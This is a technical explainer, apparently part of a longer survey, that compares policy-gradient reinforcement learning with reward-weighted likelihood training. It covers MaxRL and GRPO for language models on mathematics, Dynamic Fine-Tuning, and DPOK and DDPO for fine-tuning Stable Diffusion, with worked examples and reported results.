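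Fitting filtered samples and following the policy gradient can produce different models even on a single question. The running example starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If we change it so that A is wrong and B and C are both correct, a complete fit to the filtered samples gives (0, 0.75, 0.25), so B stays three times as common as C. The policy gradient takes small steps on fresh samples, and its first step raises z(B) by 0.18 and z(C) by 0.06 per unit of learning rate. B and C earn the same reward, so the reward does not stop B's lead from growing, and by the time 99% of answers are correct, B is about 24 times as common as C.

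### The pass rate and its logarithm

When a model trains on many questions, the training method also determines how much weight easy and hard questions get. Let s be the model's pass rate on a question, which is the total probability it assigns to correct answers. Expected reward is the average of s over the questions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes a method called MaxRL, which maximises the average of log s instead.

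The gradient of the pass rate is the policy gradient for a reward of 0 or 1:

∇s = Σ p(x) ∇log p(x), summed over the correct answers.

Dividing both sides by s gives

∇log s = Σ (p(x)/s) ∇log p(x), again over the correct answers.

The ratio p(x)/s is the probability of x given that the answer is correct, so the right-hand side is the average of ∇log p(x) over correct answers only. REINFORCE averages over all answers and counts the wrong ones as zero, so its expected update is the same average multiplied by s.

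Suppose the model solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. REINFORCE multiplies the average log-probability gradient of the correct answers by 0.9 for the first question and 0.1 for the second. If training instead maximises the logarithm of the success probability on each question, both multipliers are 1.

The size of each update depends on both these multipliers and the gradients of the correct answers, which tend to be larger for a hard question. If each question had one adjustable number z, with s = 1/(1 + e^−z), the average gradient over correct answers would be 1 − s. REINFORCE would move z by 0.09 on both questions, while the logarithm would move it by 0.1 on the easy question and 0.9 on the hard one. Whether we compare the multipliers or the updates, the logarithm shifts the balance toward the hard question by a factor of nine.

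The direction of a filtering loop's first step depends on how many correct answers the loop keeps for each question. If it keeps all of them, as Wu and colleagues did for their filtered dataset, the easy question contributes nine times as many training examples as the hard one, and the first step follows the average pass rate. If it keeps the same number for each question, the first step follows the average logarithm of the pass rate. Song and colleagues describe this difference in terms of likelihood. REINFORCE and MaxRL fit the same distribution of correct answers, but REINFORCE weights each question by its pass rate.

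Whether the average pass rate or its average logarithm is the better objective can depend on how many answers the user will draw. Suppose one model has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two questions, and a second has 0.6 and 0.35. The first has the higher average pass rate, 0.5 against 0.475, so it is the better choice for someone who will take a single answer to each question. The second has the higher average logarithm, −0.78 against −1.20. If the user can draw eight answers per question and run a checker on them, the second model solves 98% of the questions on average and the first only 78%. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts pass@k, or coverage when k is large.

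### What more samples per question change

The trainer draws N answers to each question, K of which are correct. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct answers' log-probabilities and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and makes no update when K is zero.

We can work out the expected MaxRL update in two steps. When at least one answer is correct, the correct answers are fair draws from the distribution of correct answers, so their average gradient has an expected value of ∇log s. The probability of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^N, so the expected update is

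(1 − (1 − s)^N) ∇log s.

With N = 1, this is s ∇log s = ∇s, the REINFORCE update. As N grows, the factor multiplying ∇log s approaches one for any question the model has a nonzero chance of solving.

| Answers per question | Factor at s = 0.9 | Factor at s = 0.1 | Factor at s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.016 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.062 |

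With 16 answers, the nine-to-one ratio falls to about 1.2 to one. The question with a pass rate of 0.001 still has very little influence, though 16 times as much as under REINFORCE.

Tajwar and colleagues reach the same result through a series:

log s = −(1 − s) − (1 − s)²/2 − (1 − s)³/3 − …

Here (1 − s)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. The first term is s − 1, which is the pass rate minus a constant, so the MaxRL paper describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. Drawing N answers and dividing by K gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the first N terms. Drawing more answers per question makes the gradient estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but in MaxRL it also changes the objective by adding terms.

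The working version of MaxRL makes limited use of wrong answers. To reduce noise, it subtracts the average gradient of all N answers, which gives each wrong answer a weight of −1/N. Like a baseline, the subtracted term has an expected value of zero. Skipping the subtraction on questions with no correct answers slightly changes the expected update, which then follows N − 1 terms of the series instead of N.

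GRPO differs from MaxRL only in its divisor. Both subtract the average reward for the question, but MaxRL then divides by that average, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(s(1 − s)). In expectation, GRPO therefore multiplies ∇s by 3.3 at pass rates of both 0.9 and 0.1, by 2 at 0.5, and by 10 at 0.99. The two questions in the example keep their nine-to-one ratio, and questions the model almost always answers correctly get extra weight. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this extra weight contributes to the loss of variety others have observed under GRPO, but they leave this to future work.

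### MaxRL on images, mazes and mathematics

Image classification allows a direct test because the probability of the correct label can be computed, which makes exact maximum likelihood training possible. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet separately with exact maximum likelihood, REINFORCE and MaxRL. REINFORCE and MaxRL received a reward of 1 when a sampled label was correct. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial pass rate, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL learned from the same sparse feedback and, with enough samples, closely tracked exact maximum likelihood.

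The next test compared MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO on a million different mazes, using a small network with about three million parameters. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same question. RLOO with 128 attempts per maze ended below MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 ended below MaxRL with 16. With both GRPO and RLOO, pass@k was hardly higher than pass@1. Repeated attempts add little when a model solves each maze either nearly every time or nearly never.

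When training questions were limited, MaxRL improved more slowly at first than GRPO and RLOO. Tajwar and colleagues trained the small language model SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 and kept improving until the end of training. Pass@k also held up much better under MaxRL than under GRPO and RLOO, where it fell sharply.

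The largest runs used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model was trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's single-answer accuracy. It also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same pass@k. This reduction requires such a checker when the model is in use, which is realistic for formal proofs and some programming tasks but not for most questions people ask.

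Tajwar and colleagues conclude that MaxRL is at least as good as existing methods on both accuracy and coverage in every setting they tried. A later comparison by Song and colleagues, a team that includes Tajwar, is less favourable. They trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model on mathematics mixed with a small share of ordinary text. REINFORCE gave higher accuracy on mathematics but lower coverage than MaxRL. It also did better on two science benchmarks and on held-out text. We would expect this kind of trade-off from the two-question example, because when a model has limited capacity, training it more on hard questions can reduce its accuracy on easier ones.

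### One loss for every stage of training

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, midtrain it on a smaller and more selective body, apply supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and finish with reinforcement learning. The first three stages already maximise likelihood, and Song and colleagues use the MaxRL result to train the fourth with the same loss. A correct answer gets a weight of N/K, the reciprocal of the measured pass rate, while a wrong answer gets zero and ordinary training text gets one. A single trainer can then draw all of these from a shared pool in any proportion. The usual stages are the special case in which the pool holds one kind of data at a time.

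The answers in the pool come from a recent copy of the model, and the trainer fits the current model to the correct ones without weighting them by importance ratios. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the result is generally not the MaxRL gradient of the current model. In the terms of the first section, this is reward-weighted likelihood training on slightly old samples, and it becomes online reinforcement learning only to the extent that the copy stays close to the current model.

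Song and colleagues first tested the system on a model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch and then taught to solve reasoning puzzles. The best mixed schedules ended with higher accuracy than the best staged schedule, including on puzzles larger than any in training, but staged training was more accurate at intermediate compute budgets. With the 0.76-billion-parameter model, raising the share of midtraining text during reinforcement learning from 0 to 5% left accuracy on mathematics almost unchanged and reduced the loss on held-out text, but it lowered accuracy on coding. They also tried to preserve the starting model's abilities with a KL penalty toward that model, but no penalty strength they tested matched the mixture on both mathematics and retention.

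The main comparisons use MaxRL on both sides, so they test how data is mixed, not how questions are weighted. They do show a practical use for the likelihood form, which lets a trainer add demonstrations or ordinary text to reinforcement learning without a second loss and a coefficient to balance it, although the trainer still has to choose the proportions.

### Fine-tuning read as reinforcement learning

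The connection also runs the other way, since ordinary fine-tuning on expert answers can be written as a policy gradient. Let x* be the expert's answer to a question. Fine-tuning follows ∇log p(x*), and Wu and colleagues rewrite this as an average over the model's own answers:

∇log p(x*) = Σ p(x) · (r(x)/p(x)) · ∇log p(x),

where r(x) is 1 if x is exactly the expert's answer and 0 otherwise. Every term except the one for x* vanishes, and in that term the two probabilities cancel. Compared with the policy gradient, the formula has an additional weight of 1/p(x). Fine-tuning is therefore reinforcement learning with a very strict checker and an implicit weight of one over the model's probability of the answer.

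Wu and colleagues regard this weight as a defect. It becomes very large when the model gives an expert answer very little probability, and they argue that training then overfits rare examples. They correct this with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, described in the previous section, which multiplies the loss by p(x*) to cancel the weight. They treat this factor as a constant when computing the gradient.

The correction works only in a modified form. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability below one in a billion, so multiplying by that probability leaves almost no training signal. When Wu and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy was 15.8%, slightly below the 15.9% before training. They therefore multiply the loss on each token by that token's own probability. This version maximises the expected number of tokens that the model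 would guess correctly if it guessed each one from the expert's preceding text. This differs from the probability of producing the whole answer, so the derivation motivates the modified method but does not fully justify it.

After training on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% on mathematics with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 37.2% and 23.6%. Wu and colleagues also applied the token weights to the 140,000 filtered answers that the 1.5B model had written. Accuracy rose to 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for plain filtering and 32.0% for GRPO. Training on a fixed dataset with the right weights can thus compete with online training, at least for one small model and a GRPO run that drew only four answers per question.

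Dynamic Fine-Tuning failed on factual questions. Wu and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 31.2% to 30.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.6%. In the medical tests by Zhu and colleagues, Dynamic Fine-Tuning with 10,000 examples did worse than no training, but more data helped. It scored 33.1% with 30,000 examples, against 36.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 38.1% with 100,000, against 35.7%.

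Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, offer an explanation that fits most of these results. They compared log-likelihood with an objective that maximises the token's probability itself, which is essentially Dynamic Fine-Tuning, in seven domains. The better choice depended on how well the base model already predicted the training text. Their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B show the pattern:

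| Training task | Average token probability before training | Accuracy with log-likelihood | Accuracy with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles | about 0.01 | 1.3% | 0% |

On the same puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B reached 35.2% with log-likelihood and 0% with the probability objective. To isolate the cause of the gains on mathematics, Li and colleagues kept the ordinary log-likelihood but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 17.0% to 32.0%, close to the 32.8% it reached with the probability objective. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not training on low-probability tokens. The model cannot learn a task this way if those tokens contain what it needs to learn.

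A second correction starts from the lower bound in the previous section. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, tighten the bound by weighting each example by an importance ratio with a reference model in the denominator. If the reference model produced the data, the result is the policy gradient, as in the first section. If the reference model is the starting model, every weight begins at one, even for unfamiliar examples, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives unfamiliar tokens small weights from the start. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and results competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning methods.

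*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes this method as a baseline, with the ratio limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. The method trained in much the same way as the paper's own proposal but scored lower, with 17.6% on the same AIME problems. AIME scores depend heavily on the base model and the training data, so the gap between 17.6% and 66.7% is not by itself evidence of a failed replication.

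MaxRL and Dynamic Fine-Tuning seem to conflict, because Tajwar and colleagues add a factor of 1/s while Wu and colleagues remove a factor of 1/p. These are the same kind of factor, since ordinary fine-tuning is the logarithmic objective with a checker that accepts only the expert's exact text. Both methods can help, probably because they train on text from different sources. In MaxRL the model generates the correct answers itself, so they seldom contain tokens to which it assigns very low probability, and 1/s mainly raises the weight of hard questions. An expert's solution contains many tokens that reflect only the expert's phrasing. Wu and colleagues found that, after Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let". A factor of 1/p gives such tokens a large share of the training signal, even though replacing them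 would rarely make the solution wrong.

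## Stable Diffusion on a fixed image set against online updates

Researchers who fine-tune image generators usually depend on a reward model, because a program can't check whether a picture shows a dog on the moon and looks good, as it can check the answer to an arithmetic problem. They also lack an exact likelihood, so reward-weighted training has to weight the denoising loss instead. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled comparison of reward-weighted training and online reinforcement learning under these conditions. Both methods started from the same image generator and used the same reward model and number of images. The online method earned higher rewards and produced better-looking images, but the methods differed in more than how recently their training images were generated.

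### Better matches, worse colours

The comparison grew out of a problem in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), in which Lee, Liu and colleagues tried to correct Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open text-to-image model that often gets the number of objects wrong. They generated 27,528 images from simple prompts such as "Two blue dogs in the forest", and people marked each image as a good or bad match for its prompt. A small network then learned to predict these labels. Its output lies between 0 and 1, so it can be used directly as a weight.

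Lee and colleagues trained the model with the reward-weighted loss on images it had generated before training began. To limit overfitting, they added the unweighted loss on 625,000 images from a public collection of the kind used for pretraining.

Nine raters compared the fine-tuned model's images with the original model's on 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven raters found that the fine-tuned model's image matched the prompt better. But the raters slightly favoured the original model's image quality. After fine-tuning, the model produced over-saturated images for some prompts, and it sometimes duplicated objects or produced less varied images.

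The choice of training images greatly affected quality. FID, in the table below, measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better.

| Images used in fine-tuning | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Generated images and pretraining images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

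Lee and colleagues suspected that the saturated colours came from the reward, because similar images had ranked highly in their training set, but another of their experiments suggests that the reward was not the whole cause. They drew 16 images per prompt from the original model and kept the four with the highest reward. Raters found that these matched the prompts much better than random draws, with no loss of quality. In a direct comparison, raters judged that the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompts better than the selected images but were clearly worse in quality.

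A perfect weighted fit should not damage images more than this selection of four images out of 16 does. The fit would multiply each image's probability by its reward divided by the average reward. With a maximum reward of 1 and an average of 0.43, no image could become more than 2.3 times as common, whereas the selection can make the best images up to four times as common. Much of the damage therefore probably came from the fit missing its target, for instance by overfitting a small set of images. The improvement in FID as Lee and colleagues added more images is consistent with this. They expected online reinforcement learning to do better because it would draw new samples during training and could include a KL penalty.

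### The same number of images for each method

Fan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, tested that expectation. They again used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights. The reward came from ImageReward, an open-source model trained on human assessments of images. Its scores can be negative. Each training run used one of four prompts: "A green colored rabbit", "A cat and a dog", "Four wolves in the park" or "A dog on the moon".

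Fan and colleagues call reward-weighted training the supervised method. It drew all 20,000 of its images from the original model before training, then took 8,000 gradient steps on batches of 128, using each image about 50 times. The online method alternated between drawing ten images from the current model and taking five gradient steps, until it had also generated 20,000 images. It used the policy gradient on each denoising step, with clipped importance ratios.

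Both methods also penalised moving away from the original model. For the online method, the penalty would ideally be the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' distributions of finished images, but this is intractable. Fan and colleagues prove that the sum of the KL divergences at the individual denoising steps is at least as large, so they penalise that sum instead. Each step draws from a Gaussian of fixed variance, so its KL divergence is the squared distance between the two models' predicted means, divided by twice the variance.

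DPOK uses an incomplete gradient of this penalty. Changing one denoising step also changes which noisy images the model reaches later, and Fan and colleagues leave this effect out to save computation. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compares DPOK's gradient with the exact one. For each step, DPOK counts only that step's departure from the original model, while the exact gradient also counts the departures that follow. Fan and colleagues report that training works well without the missing part.

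### Two penalties for a fixed set

To make the comparison fairer, Fan and colleagues derived two KL penalties, KL-D and KL-O, for the supervised method. Both start from KL(q ‖ p), where q is the original model and p is the model being trained. The online method's penalty uses the opposite order, KL(p ‖ q).

Minimising KL(q ‖ p) is the same as ordinary likelihood training on the original model's images. The supervised method already trains on those images with weight r(x), so adding γ times the penalty just changes the weight to r(x) + γ. This is KL-D, where D refers to data. Let x be a clean image, x_t the same image with noise added, and f(x_t) the model's estimate of the clean image. Leaving out a factor that depends on the noise level, the loss is

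(r(x) + γ) ‖x − f(x_t)‖².

The constant γ makes the weights more equal. In the running example, the model starts from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and γ = 2 changes the weights from 0, 1 and 3 to 2, 3 and 5. A complete fit then gives (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) and an expected reward of 0.92, compared with (0, 0.5, 0.5) and 2.0 without the constant. The new target mixes 23% of the fit without the constant with 77% of the original model.

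KL-O, where O refers to output, keeps the reward as the weight and adds a second term:

r(x) ‖x − f(x_t)‖² + γ ‖f₀(x_t) − f(x_t)‖².

Here f₀ is the original model's estimate. The second term penalises any difference between the two models' denoising outputs for the same noisy image, which is nearly the same quantity as in the online penalty. According to *DLPO* (2024), which applies similar methods to speech generation, DPOK's implementation computes its KL term as the distance between the two models' noise predictions. The online method measures that distance on noisy images the current model has just produced, whereas KL-O measures it on noised copies of the fixed set.

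Fan and colleagues derive KL-O as a looser bound than KL-D, citing the triangle inequality. That inequality does not hold in general for squared distances. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The bound does hold on average if f₀(x_t) is exactly the mean of all the clean images that could have produced x_t. In that ideal case, KL-D and KL-O have the same expected gradient, because the deviations of individual images from f₀(x_t) average to zero.

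Fan and colleagues tried both penalties on the green rabbit prompt, with γ at 0.1, 1, 2 and 5. KL-D improved visual quality very little even at the largest value, and it tended to lower the reward. KL-O noticeably reduced the over-saturation, but at large γ it also greatly lowered the reward. No setting of either penalty achieved both a high reward and high visual quality, while the online method did. The main comparison uses KL-O with γ = 2.

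The saturated colours may come from applying guidance twice, once to the training images and again at generation. Stable Diffusion usually generates images with guidance, which exaggerates the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. Strong guidance tends to over-saturate colours, and a model trained on guided images would add a second round of exaggeration when it generates with guidance. KL-D would not help, since it adds weight to the same guided images, whereas KL-O pulls the model back toward its original predictions. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results for both penalties.

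### Scores and human judgements

Both methods raised the ImageReward score on their training prompts, and the online model scored higher in all four cases. Fan and colleagues also used an aesthetic predictor, a network that rates how attractive an image is. The supervised models scored lower on it than the online models, and sometimes lower than the original model, despite the KL penalty. They often produced over-saturated images, as in the earlier work.

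The human comparison used 160 images per model type, 40 for each prompt. Eight raters saw sets of four images from each method, generated from the same random seeds, and chose the better set for matching the prompt and for image quality, giving 40 comparisons and 320 verdicts on each question. Raters consistently preferred the online method on both. The human verdicts matter because the online method trained directly on ImageReward, so a higher ImageReward score alone could have reflected errors in the reward model. The spread that Fan and colleagues report is between raters, so it does not measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

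When trained on the green rabbit prompt without a KL penalty, the online model also produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, so fresh samples alone did not prevent the problem. With the penalty, the online model kept both a high reward and a high aesthetic score, while the supervised model gained visual quality but lost reward.

### Three explanations for the online advantage

Fan and colleagues give three reasons to expect the online method to do better. It can move to a different distribution of images, it measures the KL penalty on new samples, and it scores new samples with the reward model.

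The argument about distributions is that supervised training only imitates good examples from the original model, while online training can find images outside that model's range. "Outside" has to mean rare here, because a diffusion model gives almost every image some probability, and the KL penalty would be infinite if the trained model produced images that the original never could. A kind of image that the original model produces once in a thousand draws appears about 20 times in the fixed set, while one that it produces once in a million draws probably doesn't appear at all. Online training can make these rare images more common in stages.

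But the supervised method would be limited even if the fixed set covered everything, because its weights are so flat. If the average reward is m and its variance is v, a complete fit with weights r + γ raises the average to

m + v/(m + γ).

More images from the original model do not raise this limit. The family of weights r + γ that Yang and colleagues derive offers another way to understand it. Fitting with these weights maximises expected reward minus a penalty on the squared relative change in each output's probability, provided no weight is negative, and a larger γ means a stronger penalty. The online method's penalty was much weaker. Its reward had a coefficient of 10 and its KL term a coefficient of 0.01, so by the formula in the first section its target is roughly proportional to q(x) exp(1000 r(x)). The implementation's distance is not exactly a KL divergence, and training stops long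 before it reaches this extreme target, but the two methods still had very different target distributions.

Fan and colleagues also tested the prompt "Four roses", for which the original model tends to draw whiskey because a brand has that name. Online training taught it to draw flowers and raised the average ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12. They report no supervised run on this prompt, but we can estimate what one would achieve. Suppose 5% of the original images show flowers and score 1.1, and the rest score −0.6, which gives an average close to the real one. With γ = 2, the weights are 3.1 and 1.4, and a complete fit raises the share of flowers only to about 10% and the average score to −0.42. A complete fit to the flower images alone would produce only flowers and score 1.1. The fixed set would contain about 1,000 flower images, so in this example the supervised method's gain is small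 because of the weights, not the age of the data.

The argument about the KL penalty is stronger. Suppose a fine-tuned model p behaves like the original model q 90% of the time, but in the other 10% it produces a type of distorted image that the original makes once in a million draws. The supervised method's divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is only 0.11, because it averages over the original model's images, which almost never include the distorted type. The online method's divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is 1.06. A penalty measured on the fine-tuned model's own samples can therefore reflect new faults as they appear, which a penalty measured on the fixed set mostly misses. The runs with and without the penalty are consistent with this, but they cover only one prompt and don't show how much of the benefit comes from the new samples and how much from the weaker penalty that the online method needed.

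Fan and colleagues also expect the online method to benefit more from the reward model's ability to generalise. Both methods used 20,000 reward-model scores, but the supervised method scored only the original model's images, while the online method also scored images that the original would rarely produce. If the reward model scores those images inaccurately, training on them could become a risk instead.

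Fan and colleagues checked ImageReward against human labels. It gave the higher score to the image that people preferred in 74% to 86% of pairs across the four kinds of simple prompt, and in 65% of pairs for complex prompts written by users. But the images for the simple prompts came from a pretrained model, so those figures don't show how accurate the scores are on images from a model that has already trained against them. The human comparison is better evidence, since the raters judged images from the fine-tuned models and preferred the method that the reward model scored higher.

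### One prompt and one round

Each model in the main comparison learned a single prompt, with 20,000 images devoted to it. Lee and colleagues had at most 60 labelled images per prompt, spread over about 2,700 prompts. Training on many prompts raises problems that this design avoids, such as how much weight easy and hard prompts should get. Fan and colleagues did train the online method on larger sets, using 50,000 images per run:

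| Prompt set | Number of prompts | ImageReward before and after | Aesthetic score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 104 | 0.22 → 0.55 | 5.39 → 5.43 |
| DrawBench | 183 | 0.13 → 0.58 | 5.31 → 5.35 |

The online method therefore works on more than one prompt at a time, but there are no supervised multi-prompt runs to compare it with. Training on several prompts also required a weaker KL penalty, larger sampling batches and a value function, a network that predicts the reward from a partly denoised image and serves as a baseline. On "A dog on the moon" alone, adding the value function raised the ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51. A baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so this gain came from less noisy gradient estimates. Because such a change can affect the score this much, the size of the gap between two methods depends heavily on how well each has been tuned.

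The supervised method also had only one round, so it missed the gains that reward-weighted regression can make by refitting to fresh samples. The online method had 2,000 rounds, a different gradient, steeper effective weights and a penalty in the other direction, and its advantage could come from any of these. Isolating the effect of fresh data would require giving the weighted method new images during training too, as Yang and colleagues later did.

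## Stable Diffusion with fresh samples in both methods

The online method also does better than reward-weighted training when both get new images, so a fixed image set can't be the only reason reward-weighted training does worse. Black and colleagues ran reward-weighted regression in repeated rounds, each on images from the latest model, and compared it with a policy gradient method they call denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). DDPO reached higher rewards on all three of their tasks. But the methods still differed in how they treated the likelihood, whether weights could be negative, and how many steps they took on each batch.

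### One action or fifty

Both methods are designed to increase the expected reward of the finished image. RWR treats the whole image x₀ as a single action given the prompt c. Since log p(x₀ | c) is intractable, RWR uses the bound on it from which the denoising loss is derived.

DDPO treats each denoising step as an action. With 50 steps, the model starts from pure noise x₅₀ and produces x₄₉, then x₄₈, and so on down to x₀. At each step the state is the prompt, the step number t and the noisy image x_t, and the action is the next image x_{t−1}. The reward is zero until the last step and r(x₀, c) there, so a path earns exactly what its image earns. A standard sampler draws each action from a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ_t² and a mean μ that the network computes, which gives

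log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant.

A positive reward moves the mean toward the x_{t−1} that the sampler drew, and a negative reward moves it away. DDPO therefore reinforces the random choices that led to good images.

A small example shows how the bound used by RWR can mislead. Suppose output C, with its probability of 0.1, can arise along two denoising paths, one with probability 0.09 and the other with 0.01. Suppose also that adding noise to C leads back along either path equally often. The bound is then

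½ log(0.09/0.5) + ½ log(0.01/0.5) = −2.81,

while the true value, log 0.1, is −2.30. If training changes both path probabilities to 0.05, the bound rises to −2.30, but C is no more common than before. In general, as *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) explains, the bound equals the log-likelihood minus a KL divergence, so raising it can mean raising the likelihood or only shrinking the divergence. The paper counts both as useful, because a smaller divergence makes the bound more accurate.

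DDPO doesn't need the bound because it uses the path that produced the image. The gradient of the path's log-probability, averaged over all the model's paths to a given image, equals the gradient of log p(x₀ | c). A single path gives only a noisy estimate of that average.

### Two estimators and two weightings

The simpler version of DDPO is REINFORCE applied to the denoising steps:

∇J = average of r(x₀, c) Σ ∇log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c).

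The sum runs over the steps of a path and the average over paths from the current model, so each batch allows only one update. The second version takes several updates per batch and multiplies each term by an importance ratio,

ρ_t = p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c),

where p_old is the model that drew the batch. The ratio corrects for the changed probability of one action, but not for the different noisy images that the updated model would reach. DDPO therefore clips it as PPO does, which makes the objective for each step

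min(ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where A is the normalised reward. Black and colleagues needed ε = 0.0001, far smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning. Even if all 50 steps reached the upper limit, the ratio for the whole path would be only about 1.005.

The RWR runs used either the exponential weight, exp(βr)/Z with β = 0.2, or the binary weight, with a threshold that keeps the tenth of the images with the highest rewards.

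All of these methods compare images with others made from the same prompt. DDPO subtracts a running average of that prompt's rewards and divides by their standard deviation, so below-average images get negative weights. RWR normalises its exponential weights, or sets its threshold, separately for each prompt. Its weights are never negative, so a low-reward image gets a small weight or zero.

### File sizes and aesthetic scores

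Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts that each named an animal. The compressibility task rewarded images with small JPEG file sizes, and the incompressibility task rewarded images with large ones. Prompts for both tasks drew on 398 animals. The third task took its reward from an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, and its prompts came from a list of 45 common animals.

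They plotted reward against the number of images scored, since scoring is the main cost in many applications. Equal numbers of scored images meant very different training schedules:

| | DDPO, one update per batch | DDPO, clipped ratios | RWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per round | 256 | 256 | 10,000 |
| Updates per round | 1 | 4 | 400 |
| Rounds in 50,000 images | about 195 | about 195 | 5 |
| Updates in 50,000 images | about 195 | about 780 | 2,000 |

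DDPO clearly outperformed RWR on every task, though Black and colleagues show the comparison as learning curves without listing final scores. DDPO's clipped version did slightly better than its simpler one, probably because it took more steps. RWR's two weightings performed about equally well. The paper gives one pair of aesthetic scores for DDPO, on the prompt "wolf", where the average rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images.

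The aesthetic results need some caution because Black and colleagues later acknowledged a fault in their scorer. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) used results obtained directly from Black and colleagues instead of the published curves. Both methods trained against the same scorer, so the comparison still shows which one raised that score further. The fault doesn't affect the file-size tasks.

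In a separate experiment that did not include RWR, DDPO was used to train Stable Diffusion to match unusual prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The original model never succeeded on some of these prompts, so training on them alone would probably have achieved nothing. The trained model did better on them because what it learned from other prompts carried over.

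### Fresher images for RWR

RWR at first trained only the unguided prediction, although the images came from guided sampling, and its performance fell quickly after the first round. Black and colleagues suspected that each update left the guidance strength badly calibrated, which damaged the images for the next round. Training the guided prediction solved the problem. The mismatch between sampling and training resembles the double guidance suggested in the previous section as a cause of saturated colours. But training the guided prediction made no difference to the reward after a single round, so the result doesn't confirm that explanation.

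Even with this change, RWR sampled new images far less often than DDPO. Black and colleagues therefore varied the number of images RWR sampled per round. Smaller, more frequent rounds improved results up to a point and then made them worse, and no setting matched DDPO's final reward.

Because the number of updates per round stayed the same, this experiment changed how often each image was reused as well as how fresh the images were. With 10,000 images, 400 updates on batches of 128 use each image about five times, and with 1,000 images they would use each one about 51 times. The decline at high refresh rates may therefore be overfitting, and reducing the number of updates too might have narrowed the gap.

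### How far the weights could have gone

For the wolf prompt, Black and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 over 50 images, which implies that scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2. RWR's exponential weighting then gives an image one standard deviation above average at most 1.22 times the weight of an average image, so even a model that fit the weighted images perfectly would barely raise its score in one round.

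The threshold, which keeps only the best tenth of the images, favours high scores much more strongly. If the scores follow a bell curve, that tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a model that fitted it completely would gain about 0.37. A second round would keep the best tenth of that model's images, equivalent to the top 1% of the original distribution, and bring the total gain to about 0.57. The two rounds use 20,000 images, and DDPO gained 0.68 with the same number.

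In principle, then, non-negative weights could have come close to DDPO on this prompt. But the threshold did no better than the much flatter exponential weights, which suggests that the fitted models fell well short of the threshold's target. The calculation therefore suggests that the problem is more likely to be the fitting than the target, though it covers only one prompt and assumes that the bell curve holds far into its tail.

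### Varying the likelihood

Black and colleagues blame RWR's results partly on the approximate likelihood. Their comparison can't isolate this cause, because the two methods also differ in the sign of the weights and the training schedule.

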